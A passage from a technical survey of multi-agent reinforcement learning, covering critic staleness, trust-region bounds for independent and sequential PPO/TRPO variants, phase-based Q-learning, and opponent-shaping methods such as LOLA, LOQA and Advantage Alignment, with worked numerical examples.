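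In two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, VRPO won 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the poker program Slumbot over a million hands, with a stated uncertainty of ±19. Fan and Farina don't call this a decisive win, but it is notable because VRPO did no search during play and had no ready-made list of bet sizes. Early in training, its advantage estimates also varied much less than those of independent and multi-agent PPO. Lower variance alone doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, since a wrong critic can also give steady estimates.

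### When the critic is out of date

All the variances so far assume an exact critic. In games with more than one step, even a joint critic goes out of date, and the resulting error affects the methods differently.

Suppose again that the first robot at the crate lifts half the time and its partner's lifting rate has just dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. The true gradient for the first robot is now 0.05, but the joint critic still has its old values, which are 4 too high for every joint action except both robots lifting. For Q-boosting, the first robot moves first in the sequence, and the program has access to the current policies.

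| What multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | 0.05 | 3.51 |
| Sampled return minus outdated counterfactual baseline | 0.05 | 6.64 |
| COMA, outdated critic | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Q-boosting with $\lambda = 1$, outdated critic | 0.05 | 7.47 |
| Q-boosting with $\lambda = 0.95$, outdated critic | 0.02 | 4.34 |
| COMA, correct critic | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Q-boosting, correct critic | 0.05 | 0 |

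COMA's estimate now has the wrong sign. Its baseline is still unbiased, but COMA also uses the critic in place of the return, which introduces bias. When the partner waits, both of the robot's values are 4 too high and the error cancels. When the partner lifts, only the value of waiting is too high, so lifting looks less useful than it is. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but the proof assumes that the critic learns much faster than the policies.

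The bias is small compared with that of an outdated local critic, which would put the gradient at 0.75. COMA's variance is also low enough that plain REINFORCE has the smaller mean squared error only once it averages more than about 315 episodes.

Q-boosting with $\lambda = 1$ keeps the correct average, as the theorem guarantees, but it is more than twice as noisy as the plain return. Its critic still estimates the starting state's value as 5, although the true value has fallen to 0. An outdated version of the optimal baseline would only add noise if it were subtracted from sampled returns. Kuba and colleagues subtract it from the critic's action values instead, so their estimator has the same bias as COMA.

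VRPO uses $\lambda = 0.95$, for which the theorem does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. With this value, the average estimate in the crate game has the right sign but is about 60 per cent too low. VRPO also departs from the theorem by recomputing $\bar V$ with the updated policies during its passes over a batch. The actions in the batch came from the old policies, so the corrections no longer average exactly zero.

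Both errors stay small if the policies change slowly. VRPO's default settings keep the changes slow by clipping the probability ratio at 0.98 and 1.02. When Fan and Farina loosened these limits to the more usual 0.8 and 1.2, VRPO's exploitability rose from 0.081 to 0.238 in Hex and from 0.088 to 0.205 in tic-tac-toe, worse than all four other methods at the same setting.

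## Does it help if agents change slowly or take turns?

VRPO probably needed tight clipping because a critic's values stay nearly correct only if the policies change little between updates. For the same reason, small updates can help other methods that use learned values.

Small steps also make noisy gradients less harmful. Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to choose cereal or pickles and uses plain REINFORCE, so single gradient estimates average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.75. If we ignore changes in the gradient along the way, a step size of 1 raises the agent's log-odds of cereal by 1 in four breakfasts on average. But the standard deviation of the total change is 1.5, and about a quarter of the time the agent moves towards pickles instead. With a step size of 0.01, the same average change takes 400 breakfasts, but its standard deviation falls to 0.15.

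### A limit for each agent doesn't limit the team

Suppose ten robots each decide whether to go to a loading dock that needs six of them. The team loses the squared difference between six and the number that turn up. If robot $i$ goes with probability $\theta_i$, the expected reward is

$$J = -\sum_i \theta_i(1-\theta_i) - \Big(\sum_i \theta_i - 6\Big)^2$$

At $\theta_i = 0.5$ for every robot, $J = -3.5$. On average only five robots turn up, so any one robot would improve the result by going more often. If one robot raises its probability by $d$ while the others stay the same, $J$ rises by $2d$. But if all ten do this at once, $J$ changes by $20d - 90d^2$, which is negative for any $d$ above 0.22. With 100 robots and a dock that needs 51, the limit is 0.02. In general it is $2/(N-1)$ for $N$ robots, so the largest safe step shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the team.

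| How the ten robots update | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| No update | −3.5 |
| All at once, each by 0.4 | −9.9 |
| All at once, each by 0.04 | −2.84 |
| One after another, each by up to 0.4 | −0.94 |

In the last row, each robot takes the earlier robots' changes into account. The first three raise their probability to 0.9. The expected number of robots at the dock is then 6.2, so the fourth robot lowers its probability to 0.1, and the rest alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. Six robots end up at 0.9 and four at 0.1, although each had the same limit as in the second row.

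### Trust regions for independent PPO

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits how far a single agent's policy may move in one update. It relies on the bound

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the new one. $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ is the new policy's return as predicted from the states that the old policy visited, $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total-variation change in any state. Halving the change roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the penalty to about a quarter. So if the data show a direction of improvement, a small enough step in that direction is certain to help.

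The bound assumes a stationary environment. Independent and multi-agent PPO break this assumption because they clip each agent's probability ratio separately while all the agents change. With each ratio clipped between 0.9 and 1.1, the joint action's probability can still grow by a factor of 2.6 with ten agents and by a factor of 13 with 27 agents.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, derived a bound for this case in cooperative games. Let $D_j$ be the average total-variation change in agent $j$'s policy, and let $U_j$ be the gain that the old data predict from that change. For each agent $k$,

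$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^N U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^N D_j\Big]$$

They conclude that training has to limit the sum of all the agents' changes, and that one way to keep this sum below $\delta$ is to allow each agent $\delta/N$. Clipping can approximate such a limit, because a policy whose ratios all stay between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$ changes by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation.

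The recommendation makes sense, but the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement in practice. The predicted gain $U_j$ can't exceed $2\xi D_j$, so the bracket is at most

$$2\xi\Big(1 - \frac{N\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sum_j D_j$$

This is negative whenever $\gamma$ is above $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.09 for ten agents. At ordinary discount factors, the bound is therefore highest when no agent changes. Smaller steps don't help, because the penalty shrinks only as fast as the gain, whereas in TRPO the penalty shrinks faster. The theorem limits how much harm an update can do, but it can't be used to show that an update helps.

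The experiments support the practical advice better. Sun and colleagues trained independent PPO on StarCraft battles with different clipping ranges. At a fixed range of 0.1, the summed change in the policies grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. That range gave steady improvement and the best returns on all four maps compared. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially in the battles with 10 and 27 agents. For those two battles, they recommend ranges between 0.03 and 0.08. A range of 0.01 was too small even for teams of five and eight, because the policies hardly changed.

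Clipping is only a rough limit, because other updates to the same network can still push a ratio outside the clipping range. With a range of 0.1, some ratios went above 1.2 after many passes over the same data, and with a range of 0.3, some reached 1.6.

Sun and colleagues also tried clipping the joint ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios. This did better than clipping each agent's ratio separately with the same range, even with 27 agents. They suggest that dividing the limit on total change evenly among the agents may be inefficient. But the same range restricts total change much more when it applies to the product than when it applies to each of 27 ratios, so the improvement could come from a better division of the limit or from a smaller total change.

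### Taking turns

The robots at the dock did best when they updated one after another. Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms for cooperative games on this principle, heterogeneous-agent TRPO (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). "Heterogeneous" means that each agent has its own policy network and may have different observations and actions from the others. One round of training goes as follows:

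1. All agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies, and a critic supplies an estimated advantage $A(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each joint action.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent updates its policy while the others stay fixed.
4. Each later agent updates its policy in turn, taking account of the new policies of the agents before it.

The agents don't collect new episodes between turns, so in the fourth step the data still come from the old policies. To correct for this, agent $m$ multiplies each advantage by the factor

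$$M_m = \prod_{k<m} \frac{\tilde\pi_k(a_k \mid s)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid s)}$$

Suppose both agents in the Morning Game choose evenly between their two actions, and agent 1 goes first and raises its probability of cereal from 0.5 to 0.9. Agent 2 then gives past breakfasts with cereal a weight of 1.8 and those with pickles a weight of 0.2. In the reweighted data, milk is worth 2.6 more than vodka, which is correct for a partner that eats cereal 90 per cent of the time. Without the weights, the difference would be only 1.

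The guarantee of improvement uses the decomposition of the joint advantage into one contribution per agent. Together with TRPO's bound, it gives

$$J(\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) \ge J(\boldsymbol\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m=1}^N \Big[ L_m - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_m, \tilde\pi_m) \Big]$$

where $L_m$ is the predicted gain from agent $m$'s update given the updates before it, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state, and $C = 4\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)$. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes its bracket zero. If it picks the policy that maximises the bracket, the result can't be negative, and neither can the sum. The team's return therefore never falls. Small steps can achieve a real gain here, because for small changes the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

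The guarantee assumes exact advantages and exact maximisation. The practical algorithms have neither, and they replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence (HATRPO) or with clipping (HAPPO). It also doesn't ensure that the team finds the best joint policy. If the probabilities of cereal and milk both start at 0.2, agents that take turns still end up with pickles and vodka, even though the return rises at every step.

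### The noise in a product of ratios

The correction factor removes bias but adds variance, as importance weights did for old replay data. If an agent raises the probability of one of its two actions from 0.5 to 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 for that action and 0.8 for the other, with a mean square of 1.04. These mean squares multiply across agents, so after 16 such updates, the seventeenth agent needs about 1.9 times as much data for the same accuracy. If each agent raises the probability to 0.75 instead, the seventeenth needs about 36 times as much.

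Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, show how a shared reward can make this worse. In their example, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team is rewarded if at least half of them choose 1. Suppose the first agent learns from a single successful episode and raises the probability of the action it took from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. The next agent gives the same episode a larger weight, so it raises the probability of its own action at least as much. With 16 agents, the last one gives the episode a weight of at least 1.5^15, or about 438.

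They measured the effect on MuJoCo's simulated robots, scaling the advantages so that the first agent's had a variance of 1. For the last agents in the order, HAPPO's variance peaked at about 10 on a walker with six agents, about 100 on a four-legged robot with eight, and more than a million on a humanoid with 17.

Their solution is to cap the correction factor at 1:

$$L_m^{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\tilde\pi_m(a_m \mid s)}{\pi_m(a_m \mid s)} - 1\Big)\, \min(M_m, 1)\, A(s, \mathbf{a})\Big]$$

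The weighted advantages then can't have a larger mean square than the original ones, however many agents have already updated. In the MuJoCo tests, their variance stayed around 1. The change adds no settings to tune. Le and Ta applied it to both algorithms, as clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO.

The cap brings back bias because it reduces weights above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. In the Morning Game example, breakfasts with cereal get a weight of 1 instead of 1.8. Milk then appears to be worth 1.4 more than vodka. The correct difference is 2.6 and the uncorrected estimate is 1, so the method keeps only a quarter of the correction. After a large change, it can rank the actions wrongly. If agent 1 goes from 10 to 50 per cent cereal, milk is worth 1.5 and vodka 0.5, but the capped estimates are 0.3 for milk and 0.5 for vodka. A trust region would normally rule out such a jump in one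 update, and the proof bounds the bias by the sum of the earlier agents' changes.

Le and Ta also prove a convergence rate. After $K$ rounds, they pick one of the $K$ joint policies at random. An agent that changes its own policy can then gain at most about

$$\frac{\xi\sqrt{N \log |\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}$$

up to a constant factor, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions per agent and $\xi$ is now the largest absolute advantage under any policy. Cutting this gain to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The theorem assumes exact advantages, so it gives no number of episodes. They describe the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but their proof establishes only the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, because it limits an agent's average gain from a policy chosen before the draw.

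The experiments covered nine MuJoCo robot tasks, three StarCraft battles and three simple navigation and communication tasks, with at least three runs of each. Clip-HAPPO did best overall on the robot tasks and in two of the three battles. In the third battle, which had 27 agents, clip-HAPPO avoided the instability seen with HAPPO, but multi-agent PPO did slightly better than either. The navigation and communication tasks had at most three agents, and the methods' results hardly differed.

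If variance is the problem, the cap should help more when there is less data. Le and Ta tested this on six robots by cutting the number of parallel simulations from 20 to 10 and then to 5. Clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO on five robots with 10 simulations and on four with 5, so its advantage didn't grow with less data. They also acknowledge that noisy updates don't always harm training and sometimes help the agents explore.

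### Dividing one limit among the agents

HATRPO gives every agent the same limit, even if one has much to gain from changing and another has nothing. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, replace the separate limits with one total for the whole team:

$$\sum_{i=1}^N D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_i, \tilde\pi_i) \le \delta_{\text{total}}$$

HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W divide the total allowed divergence among agents in different ways. HATRPO-G repeatedly picks the agent with the largest predicted gain per unit of divergence, updates it, and subtracts the divergence it used from the total. HATRPO-W gives agent $i$ the share $\max(0, U_i/\lambda - 1)$, where $U_i$ is its predicted gain, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the shares add up to the total. The paper defines $U_i$ as the agent's average advantage under its old policy. That average is always zero, so the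 code presumably uses a different quantity.

One test game has a reward surface with two peaks, and two agents start near the lower one. With equal limits, the agents stayed there. With either of the new rules, the first agent could take larger steps, and the pair reached the higher peak. Across the benchmarks, with the same total limit, final performance was 25.2 per cent higher than HATRPO's for HATRPO-G and 22.5 per cent higher for HATRPO-W. These gains fit the suspicion that an equal split wastes part of the limit. HATRPO-G's results varied more, with a standard deviation 39 per cent larger.

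### Q-learning in phases

Turn-taking needs a training program that coordinates the updates. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) presents a method for agents that observe only the state, their own actions and their own rewards, and don't need to know that other agents exist. Training is divided into long phases. In each phase, every agent keeps to one deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions, and learns Q-values given the other agents' current policies. Because all the policies are fixed during a phase, this is ordinary Q-learning in a stationary environment.

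At the end of the phase, each agent checks whether its policy is close to the best reply according to its Q-values. If so, it keeps the policy. Otherwise, it switches to a near-best reply with some probability. It then resets its Q-values and the next phase begins.

The Morning Game shows why agents shouldn't always switch to their best reply. Suppose agent 1 eats pickles and agent 2 brings milk, so both earn nothing. Agent 1's best reply is cereal, and agent 2's is vodka. If both switch, they still earn nothing, and after the next phase they switch back. If each switches with probability one half, each phase has a 50% chance that exactly one agent switches, which makes the breakfasts match. But the pair is just as likely to settle on pickles with vodka as on cereal with milk.

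Arslan and Yüksel's theorem covers weakly acyclic games with finitely many states and actions. In such a game, the agents can reach an equilibrium from any deterministic joint policy through a sequence of switches in which one agent at a time moves to a best reply that improves on its current policy. All cooperative games with finitely many states and actions are weakly acyclic. If the random actions are rare enough and the phases long enough, then from some phase onwards the agents are at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow fast enough, the agents converge to a single equilibrium.

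The theorem doesn't give the required length of a phase, for which Arslan and Yüksel refer to known convergence rates for single-agent Q-learning. Even the Morning Game needs fairly long phases. If an agent picks randomly between its two dishes at 10 per cent of breakfasts, it eats the dish its policy doesn't choose only 5 per cent of the time. A phase then has to last 90 breakfasts for a 99 per cent chance of trying that dish at least once. More frequent random actions would speed this up, but the partner's behaviour would then differ more from its actual policy.

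*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) uses phases to look for a team's best joint policy rather than just any equilibrium. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the approach to continuous states. Its simulations of a two-agent team ran for ten phases, with phase lengths from 100 to 100,000 steps. At the longest length, each agent had about ten chances to change its policy in a million steps.

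### Two learning speeds

Phases don't help in a game like matching pennies, where no deterministic equilibrium exists and best replies cycle. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. They proved that the players' policies converge to an equilibrium if both use policy gradients and one learns much more slowly than the other. They also showed that some difference in speed is necessary. They believed theirs was the first guarantee for independent policy gradients in competitive games that holds after a finite number of episodes.

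The effect of unequal speeds is visible in matching pennies. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' distances from playing heads half the time, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their learning rates. With exact gradients,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4\eta_1 y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4\eta_2 x$$

and the quantity $x^2/\eta_1 + y^2/\eta_2$ stays constant. The circle becomes a flat ellipse. The fast player's $y$ can't go beyond 0.5 in either direction, so if it learns 100 times as fast, the slow player ends up within $0.5\sqrt{1/100} = 0.05$ of the equilibrium. It plays heads between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, even if the fast player swings all the way from 0 to 100. In effect, the slow player learns against an opponent that has already found its best reply, so it learns to avoid policies that an opponent can exploit.

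WoLF, short for "win or learn fast", makes a player learn fast when it is doing worse than its equilibrium policy would against the same opponent, and slowly otherwise. In matching pennies, the equilibrium policy earns 0 on average, so whenever neither player is at 50 per cent heads, one is winning and learns slowly while the other learns fast. As the policies circle the equilibrium, the roles swap every quarter turn, and each quarter turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{\eta_{\text{slow}}/\eta_{\text{fast}}}$. If the fast rate is four times the slow one, the distance halves each time, so a player that starts at 75 per cent heads with its opponent at 50 is at 51.6 per cent after one full turn.

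This calculation again uses exact gradients, and the player has to know its equilibrium policy. WoLF-PHC, the version for learning from experience, replaces the equilibrium policy with the player's average past policy. It compares the current policy with this average using learned values, so if those values are out of date, the player may speed up when it should slow down.

### Games with a shared potential

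In some games, gradient learners can't circle. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, studied games with a potential, a single function that changes by as much as an agent's expected return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. In a cooperative game, the potential is the team's return. When all agents take small gradient steps at once, they all increase the potential, as in the scheme of Peshkin and colleagues.

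They proved that independent policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium in all such games. According to Le and Ta, the number of updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many updates. Agents that estimate their gradients from episodes also need enough episodes per update to keep the noise low.

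It can be hard to tell whether a game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues found that a Markov potential game can contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are opposed. Conversely, a game can have a potential in each state but none overall, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next.

As in the phase-based method, the equilibrium may be a poor one. Le and Ta cite a result that sequential updating can reach the best joint policy if each agent sees the previous agents' actions before choosing its own. But agents would then have to communicate during deployment. Le and Ta consider it an open question whether trust-region methods can reach the best joint policy when agents act independently.

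### The cost of slowing down

A team that divides one limit evenly learns more slowly as it grows, because each agent's share shrinks. Turn-taking allows larger steps, but the agents can't compute their updates in parallel. Shek and colleagues found that, with 10 to 100 agents, their methods took about as long to train as HATRPO, but HATRPO also takes turns, so the comparison doesn't show whether turn-taking slows training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), who developed another sequential method called A2PO, add that earlier sequential methods need a lot of data and don't guarantee that each agent's update is an improvement.

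In a simulator, one program can limit how fast every agent changes, set the order in which they update, or fix the length of each learning phase. Robots from different companies and competing trading systems have no central program to do this. An agent that slows down on its own makes learning easier for its partners, but its own value estimates still go out of date as fast as its partners change.

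Arslan and Yüksel's agents have no information about each other, but they must still start and end their phases at the same time. Suppose agent 1's phase lasts 100 breakfasts, and its partner switches from milk to vodka after 30 of them. If agent 1 tries both dishes equally often and averages over the whole phase, it values cereal at 0.9 and pickles at 0.7. It then chooses cereal for the next phase, although its partner now brings vodka.

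Opponents that learn at different speeds also have to agree on which of them learns faster. In matching pennies, the faster learner can end up with a policy that is easy to exploit.

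## Can an agent account for how the others will learn?

Agents without a common training program can't make the others slow down or take turns, but they may be able to predict how the others will learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues would class this as theory of mind. Opponent shaping goes beyond prediction. The others learn from what happens to them, so an agent can choose its behaviour partly for its effect on their next update. ("Opponent" here means any other learner, including a partner.)

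The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, each player starts a round at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by 2. Both earn −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, yet in a single round each player does better by defecting. Over many rounds, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation, but independent gradient learners usually end up defecting.

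### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA. Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the two agents' expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1$ and treats $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its return after the partner's next update. If that update is small, it changes agent 1's return by approximately

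$$(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^\top\, \Delta\theta_2$$

The second step is to assume that the partner follows its own gradient, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$. This update depends on $\theta_1$, because agent 1's behaviour affects what the partner can gain. Differentiating through it gives agent 1 the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

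The second derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the partner's gradient, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's parameters move. (LOLA ignores the fact that $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$.)

In matching pennies, the extra term stops the circling. With $x$ and $y$ again the players' distances from playing heads half the time, $V_1 = 4xy$ and $V_2 = -4xy$. If both players use LOLA, their gradients become

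$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4y - 16\eta x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4x - 16\eta y$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, which stayed constant for ordinary gradient learners, now shrinks at the rate $32\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, if a player starts at 75 per cent heads and its opponent at 50, the player is at 52 per cent after one full cycle around the equilibrium.

The extra term is zero in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because nothing one player does changes how much the other gains by defecting. Shaping needs repeated rounds and policies that react to earlier ones. Foerster and colleagues gave each player five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for ordinary learners playing each other.

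### Estimating the extra term

When agents have only sampled episodes, they can estimate the second derivative with an extension of REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t r_{2,t} \Big( \sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_{1,l} \mid s_l) \Big) \Big( \sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_2(a_{2,l} \mid s_l) \Big)^{\!\top} \Big]$$

Ordinary REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the sum of one player's $\nabla \log \pi$ terms up to that round, whereas LOLA multiplies it by both players' sums. Suppose each player has one parameter, its log-odds of cooperating, and cooperates with probability 0.5. Each $\nabla \log \pi$ is then ±0.5, so after $t$ rounds each sum has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{t}$ and their product has a standard deviation of $0.25\,t$. At round 100, these are 5 and 25. LOLA then multiplies the result by an estimate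 of $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$, which is also noisy. If both estimates come from the same episodes, their errors are correlated and the product is biased, although larger batches reduce the bias.

Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes and a critic to reduce the noise. Pairs of LOLA agents then averaged −1.17 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, a little worse than with exact gradients. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid and earn 1 for every coin they pick up. If an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, but when LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. The figure dropped to about 60 per cent when the agents had to estimate those parameters from observed behaviour.

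The second derivative is also easy to get wrong in software. Programs usually implement REINFORCE by treating the sampled return as a fixed number and differentiating the log-probability it multiplies. This gives the right first derivative, but differentiating again can lose terms. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the true second derivative is −4 and the usual method gives −2.

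DiCE multiplies each reward by $\exp(\ell - \bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the summed log-probability of all the actions that could have influenced the reward, and $\bar\ell$ is the same sum treated as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimated return. But its derivative is $\nabla \ell$ times the factor itself, so differentiating any number of times still gives estimates that are correct on average. With DiCE, LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with a batch size of only 64, which was too small for stable learning with the original rule. The improvement may not be due to DiCE alone, because the new version also played fresh episodes against the partner's predicted next policy instead of using the linear approximation.

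Derivative estimates that are correct on average can still be noisy. DiCE allows a baseline, and *Loaded DiCE* (2019) adds a critic, which lets users trade bias against variance in second derivatives as they do in first derivatives.

### Shaping a partner through its values

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) avoids second derivatives by assuming a form for the partner's policy instead of simulating its next update. The predicted policy $\hat\pi_2(b \mid s)$ is a softmax, with a temperature of 1, over the partner's action values $Q_2(s, b)$.

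The partner's values depend on how agent 1 will respond later, so agent 1 can change the partner's choices by changing its own policy. This adds a second term to the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t A_1(s_t, a_t, b_t) \big( \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \hat\pi_2(b_t \mid s_t) \big) \Big]$$

where $a_t$ is agent 1's action and $b_t$ the partner's.

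In a two-round prisoner's dilemma without discounting, if agent 1 cooperates half the time regardless of what its partner does, the partner's value for cooperating in the first round is 1 below its value for defecting. The softmax then gives the partner a 27 per cent chance of cooperating. If agent 1 becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the second round when the partner cooperated in the first, the partner's value for cooperating rises by 0.2, and its chance of cooperating rises to 31 per cent. Agent 1 gains 0.08 from the partner's extra cooperation and loses 0.03 through its own. An ordinary policy gradient includes only the 0.03 reduction in return, so it would make agent 1 less cooperative.

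LOQA differentiates the partner's value by applying REINFORCE to the partner's sampled return. The values of the actions the partner didn't take come from a learned critic, and LOQA treats them as constants. Plain REINFORCE was too noisy here, so Aghajohari and colleagues used Loaded DiCE.

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, LOQA agents playing each other averaged a reward of 0.3 per step, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they lost only 0.05 per step. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, a version of LOLA that limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. POLA agents lost 0.03 per step against the same opponent but took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 for LOQA.

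The gap was wider on larger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. All three LOQA runs reached a strict standard for reciprocal play on grids up to 6×6, as did two of three on 7×7. No run of the two older methods, POLA and model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), reached it on any grid larger than 3×3. Aghajohari and colleagues kept the published settings for both older methods on every grid, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

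### A product of advantages

The shaping term becomes simpler if the REINFORCE estimate of the partner's value is written out. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, show that an agent can use an ordinary policy gradient with the modified advantage

$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{1,k} \Big) A_{2,t}$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly the partner responds to its values. The derivation starts from $A_{1,k}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} Q_2(s_k, b_k)$. Agent 1's policy affects this value only through its later actions, and by the policy-gradient theorem each of those contributes $A_{2,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)$. Collecting the terms for each later action gives the product. (The derivation should give all past advantages equal weight, but the printed formula discounts older ones. The code uses a plain average.)

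The result is close to tit-for-tat. The term favours actions that help the partner when the sum is positive, meaning things have gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative. In the two-round example, agent 1's average first-round advantage is +1.46 if the partner cooperated and −0.54 if it defected. Cooperating in the second round helps the partner, so the term encourages it if the partner cooperated in the first round and discourages it if the partner defected.

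Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form, apart from a factor of one minus the predicted probability of the partner's action. Under stronger assumptions, LOLA's does too. They also prove that the extra term doesn't move agents away from a Nash equilibrium. This is clearest when the equilibrium is deterministic, because the advantage of every action taken is then zero. But mutual defection is also a deterministic equilibrium, so the term can't help agents leave it once they have stopped exploring. The result is less clear for a mixed equilibrium, because the formula uses the advantages of joint actions, which are zero there only on average over the partner's actions.

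The formula needs no derivatives of the partner's policy or values, so it fits into PPO and works with continuous actions. In a bargaining game, agents trained with PPO demanded as much as possible of every item, and agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards shared well but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment avoided both problems. The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random play scores 0, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next-best methods 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, in line with the rules of an earlier contest.

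Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Companies can spend money to reduce a shared risk. At the default settings, even extreme incentives for green investment barely changed the outcome, so cooperation could improve little. The team therefore made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than PPO, with less climate spending and the same final risk. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with up to two companies and two investors, but not with more.

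Part of the explanation is that returns rise faster than the critic's predictions early in training, so the estimated advantages are positive on average. The sum of past advantages is usually positive too, which makes each agent give some weight to the others' gains, as if they shared rewards. This effect fades as the critic catches up. If returns were falling, a lagging critic would work against cooperation, because the sum would tend to be negative.

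The results have little bearing on real investment policy because the dilemma exists only at the altered setting. The training setups also differed. Under Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set of parameters, as did all investors. Agents trained with PPO did not share parameters, and PPO did worse when they did.

### Learning as a longer game

LOLA looks ahead a fixed number of updates, usually one. An agent can instead treat the partner's whole learning process as one long game in which the partner's parameters are part of the hidden state. If the partner always learns by the same rule, this longer game is stationary, and a policy gradient for it is unbiased.

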